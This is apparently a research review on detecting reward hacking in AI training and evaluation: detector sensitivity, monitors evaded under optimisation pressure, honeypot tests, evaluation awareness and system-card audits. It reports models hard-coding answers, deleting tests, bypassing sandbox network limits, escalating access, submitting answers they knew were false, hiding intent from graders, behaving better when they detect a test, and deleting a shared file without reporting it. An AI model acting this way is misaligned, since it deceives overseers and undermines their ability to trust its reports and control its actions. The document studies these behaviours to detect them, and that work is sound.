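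*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced one of those two datasets, TRACE, which contains 517 synthetic transcripts covering 54 kinds of hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. The paper defines Detection Rate as a macro F1 score, which averages performance on hacked and clean transcripts, but describes the 63 percent figure as the share of hacks detected. A detector that flagged nothing would have zero sensitivity but would still score about 33 percent on the whole dataset. Developers should therefore not use these figures as the sensitivity s either.

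Researchers usually judge other detection methods against human review, so they rarely measure the sensitivity of human review itself. The available evidence suggests that it is good but fallible. The three software engineers who checked TRACE had an agreement score of 0.78 on whether a transcript contained a hack, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. METR presumed 8,229 MALT transcripts benign without reviewing them by hand, and it expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong.

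Which transcripts are reviewed can matter as much as who reviews them. Jiang and colleagues at first judged only attempts that had passed or changed the visible tests. An audit of the rest led them to thousands of failed shortcuts, and judging those groups in full added 8,413 hacks, about a quarter of the final total.

### Why sensitivity to known hacks does not carry over

A detector's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities to each kind of hack, weighted by how common each kind is in the run:

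s = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + …

Planting hacks in a run measures the detector's sensitivity only to kinds of hacks that someone has already thought of. It doesn't show how common each kind is among the real hacks, or how often the detector catches kinds that nobody thought to plant. If a detector catches 95 percent of familiar hacks and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones, and half the hacks in a run are unfamiliar, its overall sensitivity is about 53 percent.

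The gap can be that large in practice. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues where agents had permission to cheat, the AI panel missed 2.5 percent of the 403 hacks that used leaked test answers, but half of the 18 that fitted none of the recurring categories. The true figure could be higher, because a second panel of AI models confirmed which attempts were hacks, and the count leaves out any hack that both panels failed to recognise.

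Adding a second AI judge helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. In another part of the study, a panel of entirely different models cleared 44 of 56 hacks that the first panel had cleared. But when reviewers could read the full transcript instead of only the code and score, they caught 21 of the 33 hacks that the panel had originally missed.

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer by leaving some kinds of hack out of their detectors' training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random honest attempt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored 0.99 on unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution code but only 0.76 to 0.82 on unfamiliar tampering with tests. In a new coding environment, one version scored 0.92, but the version they had chosen as best in the original environment scored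 0.63.

Training on more examples does not reliably fix this. Quan and colleagues trained a small model as a detector on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUC rose on five of the six datasets but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. How the training data defines a hack also matters. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on hacks that succeeded. These detectors recognised successful hacks well but often scored failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

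Roth and colleagues' software always detects the loopholes they plant in their games, but it cannot tell whether a model opened a file to cheat or out of curiosity, and it does not detect any other loopholes.

Developers can estimate the detector's sensitivity more realistically by asking people who did not build it to plant the hacks, and by reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of hack. They also need people to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Estimating unseen kinds from the kinds seen only once cannot replace this reading, because a kind that the detector never flags is missing from the count.

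### How training can weaken a detector

Penalising the hacks that a detector flags during training changes which hacks remain. Suppose a model hacks in 1,000 of 100,000 episodes and the detector catches 900 of them. If the developer penalises every flagged episode, training makes the flagged kinds of hack less common, while the other kinds are still rewarded. If the flagged kinds disappear and the others continue at the same rate, the next 100,000 episodes contain 100 hacks and no flags. The run looks clean because the detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90 percent to zero. This can happen even if the model does not know about the detector.

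Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that optimising a model against a monitor can teach it to obscure its hacking. Huang and colleagues cite this finding among the reasons to doubt monitors. Jiang and colleagues later measured the effect on several detectors, including one that scored solutions by the words they contained. When that detector was used as a penalty in reinforcement learning, its AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it rated most cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code. The detector scored 339 of 344 cheats below its midpoint, and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. A detector based on internal activations, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96 percent of the cheats.

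Some detectors kept working under this pressure. A strong penalty based on internal activations cut cheating from 82–91 percent of passing solutions to 1–5 percent, and the detector remained accurate. A simple classifier that used the structure of the code and any copied test values also kept working for 240 steps. These runs used small models and lasted at most 360 steps. Jiang and colleagues caution that models might evade the detectors with longer training, and that stronger models might do so sooner.

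Repairing the environment after the detector finds a hack creates a milder version of the same problem, because the remaining loopholes are more likely to be ones the detector misses. A clean second review with the same detector is then weaker evidence than the detector's original sensitivity implies. Repairing the environment is still better than penalising flagged behaviour, because a repair removes the reward for every use of that loophole, including uses the detector missed.

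Anthropic says it does not train directly against its reinforcement-learning monitors, but it does act on what they find, for example by patching a faulty environment. To limit overfitting, it recreates a detected problem as a separate test and develops the fix against that test, without using the original monitoring. It also disclosed that a technical error let the reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic is unsure how much this affected the model's reasoning, and that uncertainty matters for any detector that relies on the reasoning text.

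A developer who has used a detector to shape a run should therefore measure the detector's sensitivity again on hacks from later in training, and check the run with a second detector that had no influence on it.

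## Test tasks that offer a deliberate chance to cheat

A developer can also test the finished model directly with canary tasks, in which the tester has planted a chance to cheat and so knows in advance what a hack would look like. The results are better evidence about whether the finished model hacks than about whether hacking occurred during training, because a model that hacked during training may still not exploit any of the planted loopholes.

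### How testers build canary tasks

One design makes it impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench*, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, changes the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, so the pass rate is the hack rate and the tester needs no judge. But this rate includes only successful cheating, so a model that tries to tamper with the tests and fails is counted with the honest ones.

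A second design, used in *EvilGenie*, keeps the problems solvable and relies on hidden tests to detect hacks. These tests can miss hacks, as the previous section explained.

A third design leaves something valuable within reach and has a program watch it. Roth and colleagues wrapped text games such as Wordle and Battleship in an imitation file system, where the model can list, read and write files. They planted four kinds of loophole:

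- a hidden file that contains the solution
- a bug in the game's source code, which the model can read
- in two-player games, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions
- in two-player games, a file whose contents the opponent will see on every turn

The program flags a hack when the model reads the solution, exploits the bug, reads the opponent's instructions or writes to the opponent's file. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

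### Why tempting tasks need fewer cases

Canary tasks save effort because they raise the hack rate. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hard-coded answers on 1 of 145 sound problems but on 4 of the 9 flawed ones. If those were the true rates, a tester would need 433 sound problems for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one hack, but only 6 flawed ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate the second rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent, but even at 14 percent, 20 problems would be enough.

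Planted chances to cheat also make clean results more informative. Suppose bad models take a planted chance 34 percent of the time and acceptable models take it 5 percent of the time. Each clean case multiplies the odds that a model is bad by 0.66/0.95, or about 0.69, so nine clean cases divide the odds by more than 20. If bad models hack in 0.1 percent of ordinary tasks and acceptable models in 0.05 percent, a 20-fold reduction takes about 6,000 clean cases.

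A bound on canary tasks is not yet a bound on the hack rate in real use. The two are related by

hack rate in use = share of tasks that offer a chance × share of those chances the model takes

If 299 canary tasks are clean, the model takes fewer than 1 percent of planted chances, at 95 percent confidence. If one real task in 100 offers a chance to cheat, the hack rate on real tasks would then be below 0.01 percent. Showing this without canary tasks would take 29,956 clean cases. The calculation needs a good estimate of the share of real tasks that can be hacked. It also assumes that the model takes real chances no more often than planted ones, which is much harder to justify.

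### What the benchmarks have found

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, with five series of three games for each model in each game. On average, models exploited a planted bug in 34.8 percent of series, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, opened the solution file in 12.7 percent and tried to manipulate the opponent in 3.8 percent. The averages conceal large differences between models:

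| Model | Solution file | Planted bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Manipulating opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 mini on everything except planted bugs would have reported no reward hacking. The zeros also don't rule out hacking. In the two-player games, the lowest rate above zero is 2.9 percent, which corresponds to one hack in about 35 series. Even if the series were independent, finding no hacks in 35 of them would leave an upper bound of 8.2 percent on the hacking rate.

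In a separate experiment, most models hacked more as Roth and colleagues made the games harder, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more in two puzzles. Roth and colleagues also let models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. Models often played several games before their first hack, and after it they almost always hacked again. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this experiment, although they exploited planted bugs in 50 and 40 percent of series, respectively, on the full benchmark.

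Other benchmarks also suggest that a clean result applies only to the difficulty that the testers chose. According to Rogero, Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may hack on harder versions. Thaman also found that the model's reasoning openly justified the exploit in 72 percent of hacking episodes, so a detector that relied on such justifications would miss the other 28 percent.

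Benchmark results differ on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero reports that more capable models generally hacked more in *ImpossibleBench*, with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* (Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, found less hacking among more capable models. This may be because they can solve more of the tasks honestly. A new model's low hacking score could therefore mean that it is less willing to cheat, or only that the tasks have become easy enough for it to solve without cheating.

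Instructions have a moderate effect. All five models that Roth and colleagues tested hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when forbidden to hack, but none stopped completely. Raising the stakes made little difference, even when the models were told they would be replaced if they lost. An earlier METR test, which Rogero reproduces, found hacking in 80 percent of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer probably intended. Canary results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so reports should include the prompt's exact wording.

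### Tests of models from the second half of 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each task, the model had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string called a flag. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task, for instance by searching the web for the answer or attacking a system other than the target. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

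茄子 (2026) gives the counts in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese account of the study. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI had not designed these tasks to tempt the models, but a configuration error made one of them impossible to solve. The model kept trying until it ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert.

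Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

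Gray Swan counts other behavior besides cheating a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Cawley (2026) asks in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* whether such results mean the end of reward hacking. The test is too small to show that. If each scenario has one variant, five repeats make 125 episodes per model, so 0.8 percent is a single hack and the upper bound on the true rate is 3.7 percent. The difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent would then be about one hack against five, which could easily be chance. The difference between either figure and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance.

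The table shows what each test could have established about a model that never hacked. The last column counts all attempts at the same task as one observation, which is the safest assumption when a model tends to repeat itself.

| Test | Cases per model | Different tasks | Bound if cases are independent | Bound if each task counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 475 | – | 0.6% | – |
| *EvilGenie*, sound problems | 145 | 145 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
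| Gray Swan | 125 | 25 | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Roth and colleagues | 105 | 21 | 2.8% | 13.3% |

None of these tests could show that a model takes fewer than one in 1,000 planted chances to cheat. They are large enough to compare models that cheat often, and their designers have mostly used them for that.

The two Claude models tied on Gray Swan's test but differed on HoneyBench, a benchmark that the company Goodhart Labs is still developing. It consists of environments with tempting shortcuts, often called honeypots. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts on average and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Fable 5.2's average came mostly from two environments, and its rate was close to zero in almost all the others. A smaller benchmark that happened to omit those two would have made it look as if the model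 almost never cheated.

Human review almost removed the remaining hacks as well. peralice skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating, read Fable 5.2's explanations and at first concluded that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and that the difference materially changed what the code did. Reviewers should therefore compare the model's account with its actions before they dismiss a flag.

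### Whether the test would have caught a bad model

A model can leave a planted loophole alone because it does not hack, because it failed to notice the loophole, or because it hacks only under other conditions. Kaur argues that the value of a clean result depends on two probabilities:

- q1, the chance that the test elicits a hack from a bad model
- q0, the chance that the test elicits a hack from an acceptable model

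These take the place of the elevated and acceptable hack rates in the earlier formula for updating the odds, so n independent clean trials multiply the odds of a bad model by

((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

A useful test has a low q0 as well as a high q1. If a test catches bad models 90 percent of the time but also flags 85 percent of acceptable ones, five clean trials divide the odds that the model is bad by only 7.6. Canary tasks can have a high q0 if their rules are unclear. In Hoang's chess task, for example, a model that would have obeyed a clear rule against using the engine might still have used it under the original prompt.

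Testers can measure q1 with a positive control, a model known to cheat. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A tester who can only establish an upper bound on q0 can use that bound in the formula, which then understates the evidence.

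The control also has to resemble the kind of model the developer is worried about. Almost any canary task will catch a model trained to cheat at every opportunity, so catching one shows little about whether the task would catch subtler models. The model in *Countdown-Code*, which almost stopped hacking after one sentence was removed from the prompt, would be a more demanding control, because a canary test without that sentence would probably have missed its hacking.

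Each control model also counts as a single observation, however many tasks it attempts, so catching five out of five supports only the claim that q1 is at least 55 percent. Developers can make controls more varied by training them in different environments with different loopholes.

Models that have already misbehaved can serve as controls, without anyone having to train a model to misbehave. After incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then added tests for the behaviour, including a flag-finding exercise with a configuration error and no solution within the rules, similar to the impossible task that AISI created by accident. Running the new tests on the models involved in the incidents would be a natural check. If those models pass, the tests are not sensitive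 enough. If they fail, the tests can detect a problem that Anthropic already knows about, but might still miss other kinds of misconduct.

### Models that behave well because of the grader

Some models could pass a canary test because they expect the grader to catch them cheating. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees how to hard-code the answers to a set of tests, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly instead. The model has not hacked, but it might on a task where it expected to fool the grader.

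Axel Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research designed an experiment to tell such models apart from honest ones. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the method. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task.

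A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders wanted. Rogero adds that this tendency grew during training.

In a canary test, the same model and the same temptation can produce very different hack rates, depending on what the model believes about the scoring. A test in which the model expects honesty to score well could miss most of the hacking. Testers can vary the apparent grader, for instance by giving the same task with a grader that seems careless, one that seems strict, and no sign of a grader. If the rate changes a lot, the highest figure is the safest to report.

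Not every model trained by reinforcement learning behaves like o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, so developers need to run the experiment on their own model rather than rely on either result.

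### When the model knows it is a test

In November 2026, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt in a honeypot environment where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of attempts in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line added, the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57 to 53 percent.

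The change in Fable 5.2 is large enough to detect with about 25 attempts per prompt. Detecting a true four-point drop, like the one measured in Fable 5.1, would take about 1,900 attempts per prompt, so a small experiment cannot show that the line has no effect on the older model.

The most natural explanation for Fable 5.2's change is that it recognised a test, but a line about measuring behaviour may also work as a hint that behaviour matters, much as the rule-following prompts did in the games. Trying a line that describes the task as part of a coding-speed benchmark would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also covered only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

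A second finding from the same post supports the idea that Fable 5.2 recognises artificial temptations. peralice also gave it a task with accidentally exploitable scoring from TerminalBench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed, and by tuning its solution to the test data. Across these comparisons, it appeared to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and its advantage was mainly on the honeypots.

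Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested by inspecting its internal activity during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit results for it. The 43 percent could include transcripts in which the model behaved better than usual and others in which it treated the test as a game with no consequences.

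### Why more tasks do not solve the problem

A larger test reduces random error, but recognition affects every task in the same way. Suppose there is a probability u that a bad model recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout. If it does not, it hacks each task with probability q. Then

probability that a bad model has a clean result = u + (1 − u) × (1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. The table assumes that q is 34 percent and that an acceptable model always passes. Each entry is the factor by which a clean result reduces the odds that the model is bad.

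| Chance that a bad model recognises the test | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | over 10^18 | far more |
| 5% | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With even a 5 percent chance of recognition, the evidence stops growing well before 100 tasks. Kaur argues more generally that if a model infers it is being tested and then chooses one policy for the whole test, the results together can reveal no more about its safety than that one choice does. Using different kinds of canary task does not help either if the model recognises all of them.

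More tasks do help when a model recognises only some of them as tests. If it always behaves on the tasks it recognises, only the rest count. If it recognised 43 percent of 3,000 clean tasks, 1,710 would count, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.18 percent. If it recognised 99 percent, only 30 would count, and the bound would be 9.5 percent. To make this correction, the tester would have to know the share of tasks the model recognised, which measurements of awareness can underestimate.

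A positive control solves this problem only if it recognises tests as well as the model under examination does. Kaur warns that a control unaware of testing makes q1 look too high. An older model such as Fable 5.1 would therefore be a poor control for Fable 5.2. It cheated on more than half of the honeypot attempts whether or not the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so it would make the honeypot look like an excellent test of Fable 5.2, which may be able to recognise it as a test.

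### Realistic tasks and replayed work

The remedy is to use tasks that the model cannot distinguish from its ordinary work. One source is flawed tasks in existing benchmarks, since their designers meant them to be solved honestly. These tasks can produce very high rates of hacking. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. But a model may still recognise that these tasks come from a benchmark, even if it does not recognise the loophole as bait.

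Tests built from real work are more convincing because the request and the messy files are genuine, which gives the model far fewer signs that it is being tested. A tester can take a record of a real coding session, restore the files and conversation to a point where a shortcut was available, and let the new model continue from there. Repeating this many times from the same point gives a hack rate for that situation.

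Replay has its own weaknesses. Another model usually wrote the earlier part of the session, and the difference in style may reveal this to the model being tested. The tester must also restore or imitate every outside service the session used, and a poor imitation would be a clue that the session is a replay. Most importantly, nobody planted the shortcuts, so the tester again needs a detector for unknown kinds of hacks, and the test will miss any hacks the detector misses.

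Hacks are also rarer in real work than in honeypots. Rogero describes a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, in which nearly 2 percent of sessions contained severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight. At a rate of 2 percent, a tester needs 149 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, whereas a honeypot with a rate of 34 percent needs only 8 attempts. The extra sessions are worth running if the model would have recognised the honeypot.

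For a claim about a training run, the most relevant tasks to replay are the training tasks. The developer already has the environments, prompts and graders, and can run the final model in the exact setting where it would have learned to hack. This would catch a model like the one in *Countdown-Code*. The developer can then change one feature at a time, such as the wording, the visible grader or the difficulty, and measure how much the hack rate changes. If the rate stays the same, the developer has better reason to expect the same rate on tasks outside the test.

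## What developers found when they reviewed training transcripts

A finished training run leaves a record of everything the model tried, so developers can search that record for reward hacking instead of inferring it from later tests. The reviews some developers have published differ greatly in how many transcripts they covered and what they counted as a hack.

### Two environments in 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a review of the models' behaviour at various stages of training, but does not give the sample size. The reviewers used Clio and Docent, two AI tools for finding patterns in large collections of transcripts. They found reward hacking and tasks that were accidentally impossible. In one episode, Opus 4 had to prove a false inequality. It found a counterexample, wrote in its reasoning that it was "absolutely certain the theorem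 is false", and then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

Anthropic also measured how often a classifier flagged hacks in two training environments. Separately, it ran the models on difficult coding problems from the training tasks and checked the results with a classifier and hidden tests.

| Model | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Coding problems, classifier | Coding problems, hidden tests |
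|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 2% | 4% | 12% |

The two detectors gave different estimates of how much the newer models improved. On the coding problems, Opus 4 hacked 80 percent less than Sonnet 3.7 according to the classifier, but only 43 percent less according to the hidden tests. Either the classifier missed more of the newer model's hacks, or the hidden tests counted honest mistakes as hacks. The rates for the two training environments come from the classifier alone.

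The choice of problems also favours the newer models. Anthropic picked problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to hack, so the set includes Sonnet 3.7's worst cases but may leave out problems that only the newer models would hack.

Without sample sizes, readers cannot tell how precise the rates are. A fall from 54 to 15 percent would be convincing with 50 transcripts per model, but reliably detecting a fall from 4 to 2 percent takes about 1,100.

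### Claude Mythos Preview

The most informative review of a large run is in Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

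Most notably, Mythos Preview sometimes got around the network restrictions in its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. About 0.05 percent of all training episodes contained an attempt, and about 0.01 percent contained a successful one. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

The review also flagged a broader kind of behaviour, access escalation, in about 0.2 percent of episodes. When blocked, the model might reach a command line from a restricted graphical interface, insert commands into its tools' inputs, or recover information deliberately hidden from it. Prompting models to avoid this did not always work.

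If the sample contained 300,000 transcripts, these rates correspond to about 600 episodes with access escalation, 150 with an attempted network bypass and 30 with a successful one. If those 30 cases were independent, they would give a fairly precise estimate of the rate of successful bypasses, with a 95 percent interval of 0.007 to 0.014 percent.

A much smaller review could easily have missed the behaviour. The table gives the chance that the same review would have flagged no cases in a smaller random sample.

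| Transcripts reviewed | No successful bypass | No attempted bypass | No access escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Manual review alone would hardly have been enough. Anthropic reports that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand for its whole assessment of Mythos Preview, including tests outside training. If they had read only a random sample of 1,000 training transcripts, they would probably have seen no attempt to bypass the network restrictions.

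Reviewers need fewer transcripts if they count attempted bypasses as well as successful ones, because only about one attempt in five succeeded. They need 29,956 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of including a successful bypass, but only 5,990 for the same chance of including an attempt.

### What the Mythos Preview rates leave out

None of the three percentages is the run's total hack rate. Anthropic also reports, without rates, that the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code, invented missing data and cited sources it had not consulted. Deleting a failing test is ordinary reward hacking and could have been more common than network bypasses.

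The 15 percent figure from 2025 is the rate of coding hacks in one environment, while the 0.05 percent figure from 2026 is the rate of network bypass attempts across the whole run, so the results do not show that hacking fell between the two years. If an environment with a 15 percent hack rate supplied 1 percent of a run's episodes, it would add 0.15 percentage points to the overall hack rate, three times the rate of bypass attempts.

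The denominator also includes tasks where internet access would have been useless. Anthropic says the behaviour was rare even where it could have been viable and helpful, but gives no separate rate for those tasks.

The detector could also miss hacks because it rated summaries, and a hack omitted from the summary could not raise the rating. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found a small number of training episodes in which the model appeared to be reasoning about how a grader would score its work, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. In one case, the model appeared to be working out how to hide certain actions from the grader. Reviewers who relied on the text could have seen the actions in such an episode but not the evidence of intent.

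Rates from training are also hard to compare with rates from later use. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is a single response, and an episode can contain many. If each episode had 50 completions and each such attempt took up one of them, 0.05 percent of episodes would be 0.001 percent of completions. The rate from internal use could therefore be higher or lower than the rate from training.

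Anthropic saw reward hacking when it monitored training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use or how serious it would become. A 24-hour round of testing before internal release missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because it was so rare that spotting it took a large number of transcripts. After staff began using early versions of the model, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, loosely similar to the hacking seen in training.

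### Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic used almost the same method for its next large model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, two older Claude models summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. The hacks they found included:

- choosing what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch
- presenting an answer that the model's own reasoning had shown to be wrong, based on assumptions about the grader
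- recovering reference solutions from a project's version history or from files left over from earlier builds.

The training review gives no rates for these, so it cannot show whether such hacks had become more or less common since Mythos Preview.

Its main finding was that reasoning became illegible during long episodes in a few environments, as the model began to write in invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. In the worst case, a card puzzle, most episodes with long reasoning became incomprehensible. Anthropic says the model typically returned to more normal language just before it used a tool or answered a person. A reviewer could therefore still check the model's actions, but a detector that looks for stated plans to cheat would be much less useful.

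Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it was thinking about a grader. The model almost never wrote such thoughts down, but the signs grew during training and were disproportionately common in environments whose graders it could exploit. Reviewers could use them to choose which environments' transcripts to read first.

By September, Anthropic was looking more closely at individual environments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some environments where the model operates a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that related hacking then appeared in environments kept out of training. Anthropic audited every computer-use environment and removed the affected ones from later runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on the faulty rewards.

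Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 "successfully cheats" in training environments at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. This is encouraging, but a rate of successful cheating can fall because the model tries less often or because the environments have become harder to exploit. Attempt and success rates can differ widely. In the Mythos Preview figures, attempts to bypass the network were five times as common as successes.

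The same document discusses behaviours so rare that no feasible number of simulated test conversations could characterise them well. Anthropic considers this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. Training transcripts help because the run has already produced so many of them, but they cover only the situations that arose in training.

### Hacks concentrated in a few environments

A run's average hacking rate can hide an environment in which the model hacks constantly. *Avalon-M1* documents several such cases. The paper describes a 120-billion-parameter model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams of up to nine agents.

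The developers audited the run every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. The audits relied on four kinds of check:

- **Broken rules:** sessions that received more than one final result, or results after they should have ended.
- **Technical failures:** sessions lost to errors in the environment or the infrastructure.
- **Suspicious commands:** attempts to read the grader's files, search later versions of a project or fetch code from the internet.
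- **Unusual scores:** many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment.

For the best sessions, the developers rebuilt the finished product from the record of edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it.

Reviewers could detect some of the hacks from scores alone, without reading the transcripts. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input got this score, which was 75 percent of the best honest score.

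The developers found other hacks in the best sessions. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Instead, the agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to catch such tables, but the agent's table still matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. After the developers made deeper changes to the programs, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them.

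Reviewing the three highest-scoring sessions in each of 147 environments means checking 441 sessions per round. These sessions are not a random sample, so they can't be used to set an upper bound on the hack rate. But a hack that scores far better than honest work will soon appear among them, even if it is rare.

Many of the 305 fixes that the developers merged during the run repaired crashes or broken tasks, so that number is not a count of hacks. *Avalon-M1* also gives the number of environments repaired for each kind of reward hack:

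| Kind of hack | Environments repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | 60 | Feedback listed every hidden test by name |
| Trivial answers that score well | 16 | A graphics driver reported failure every time |
| Forbidden help in building software from scratch | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust ran one written in Python |
| Solutions left in the environment | 14 | The version history contained the later fix |
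| Badly designed rewards | 11 | The reward grew with the number of tool calls |
| Tables of stored answers | 2 | The compiler described above |

One environment can appear in several rows. The table shows how widespread the weaknesses were, but not how often the model exploited them. Despite their audit before training, the developers first noticed many of these kinds of hack from the model's attempts rather than from reading the code.

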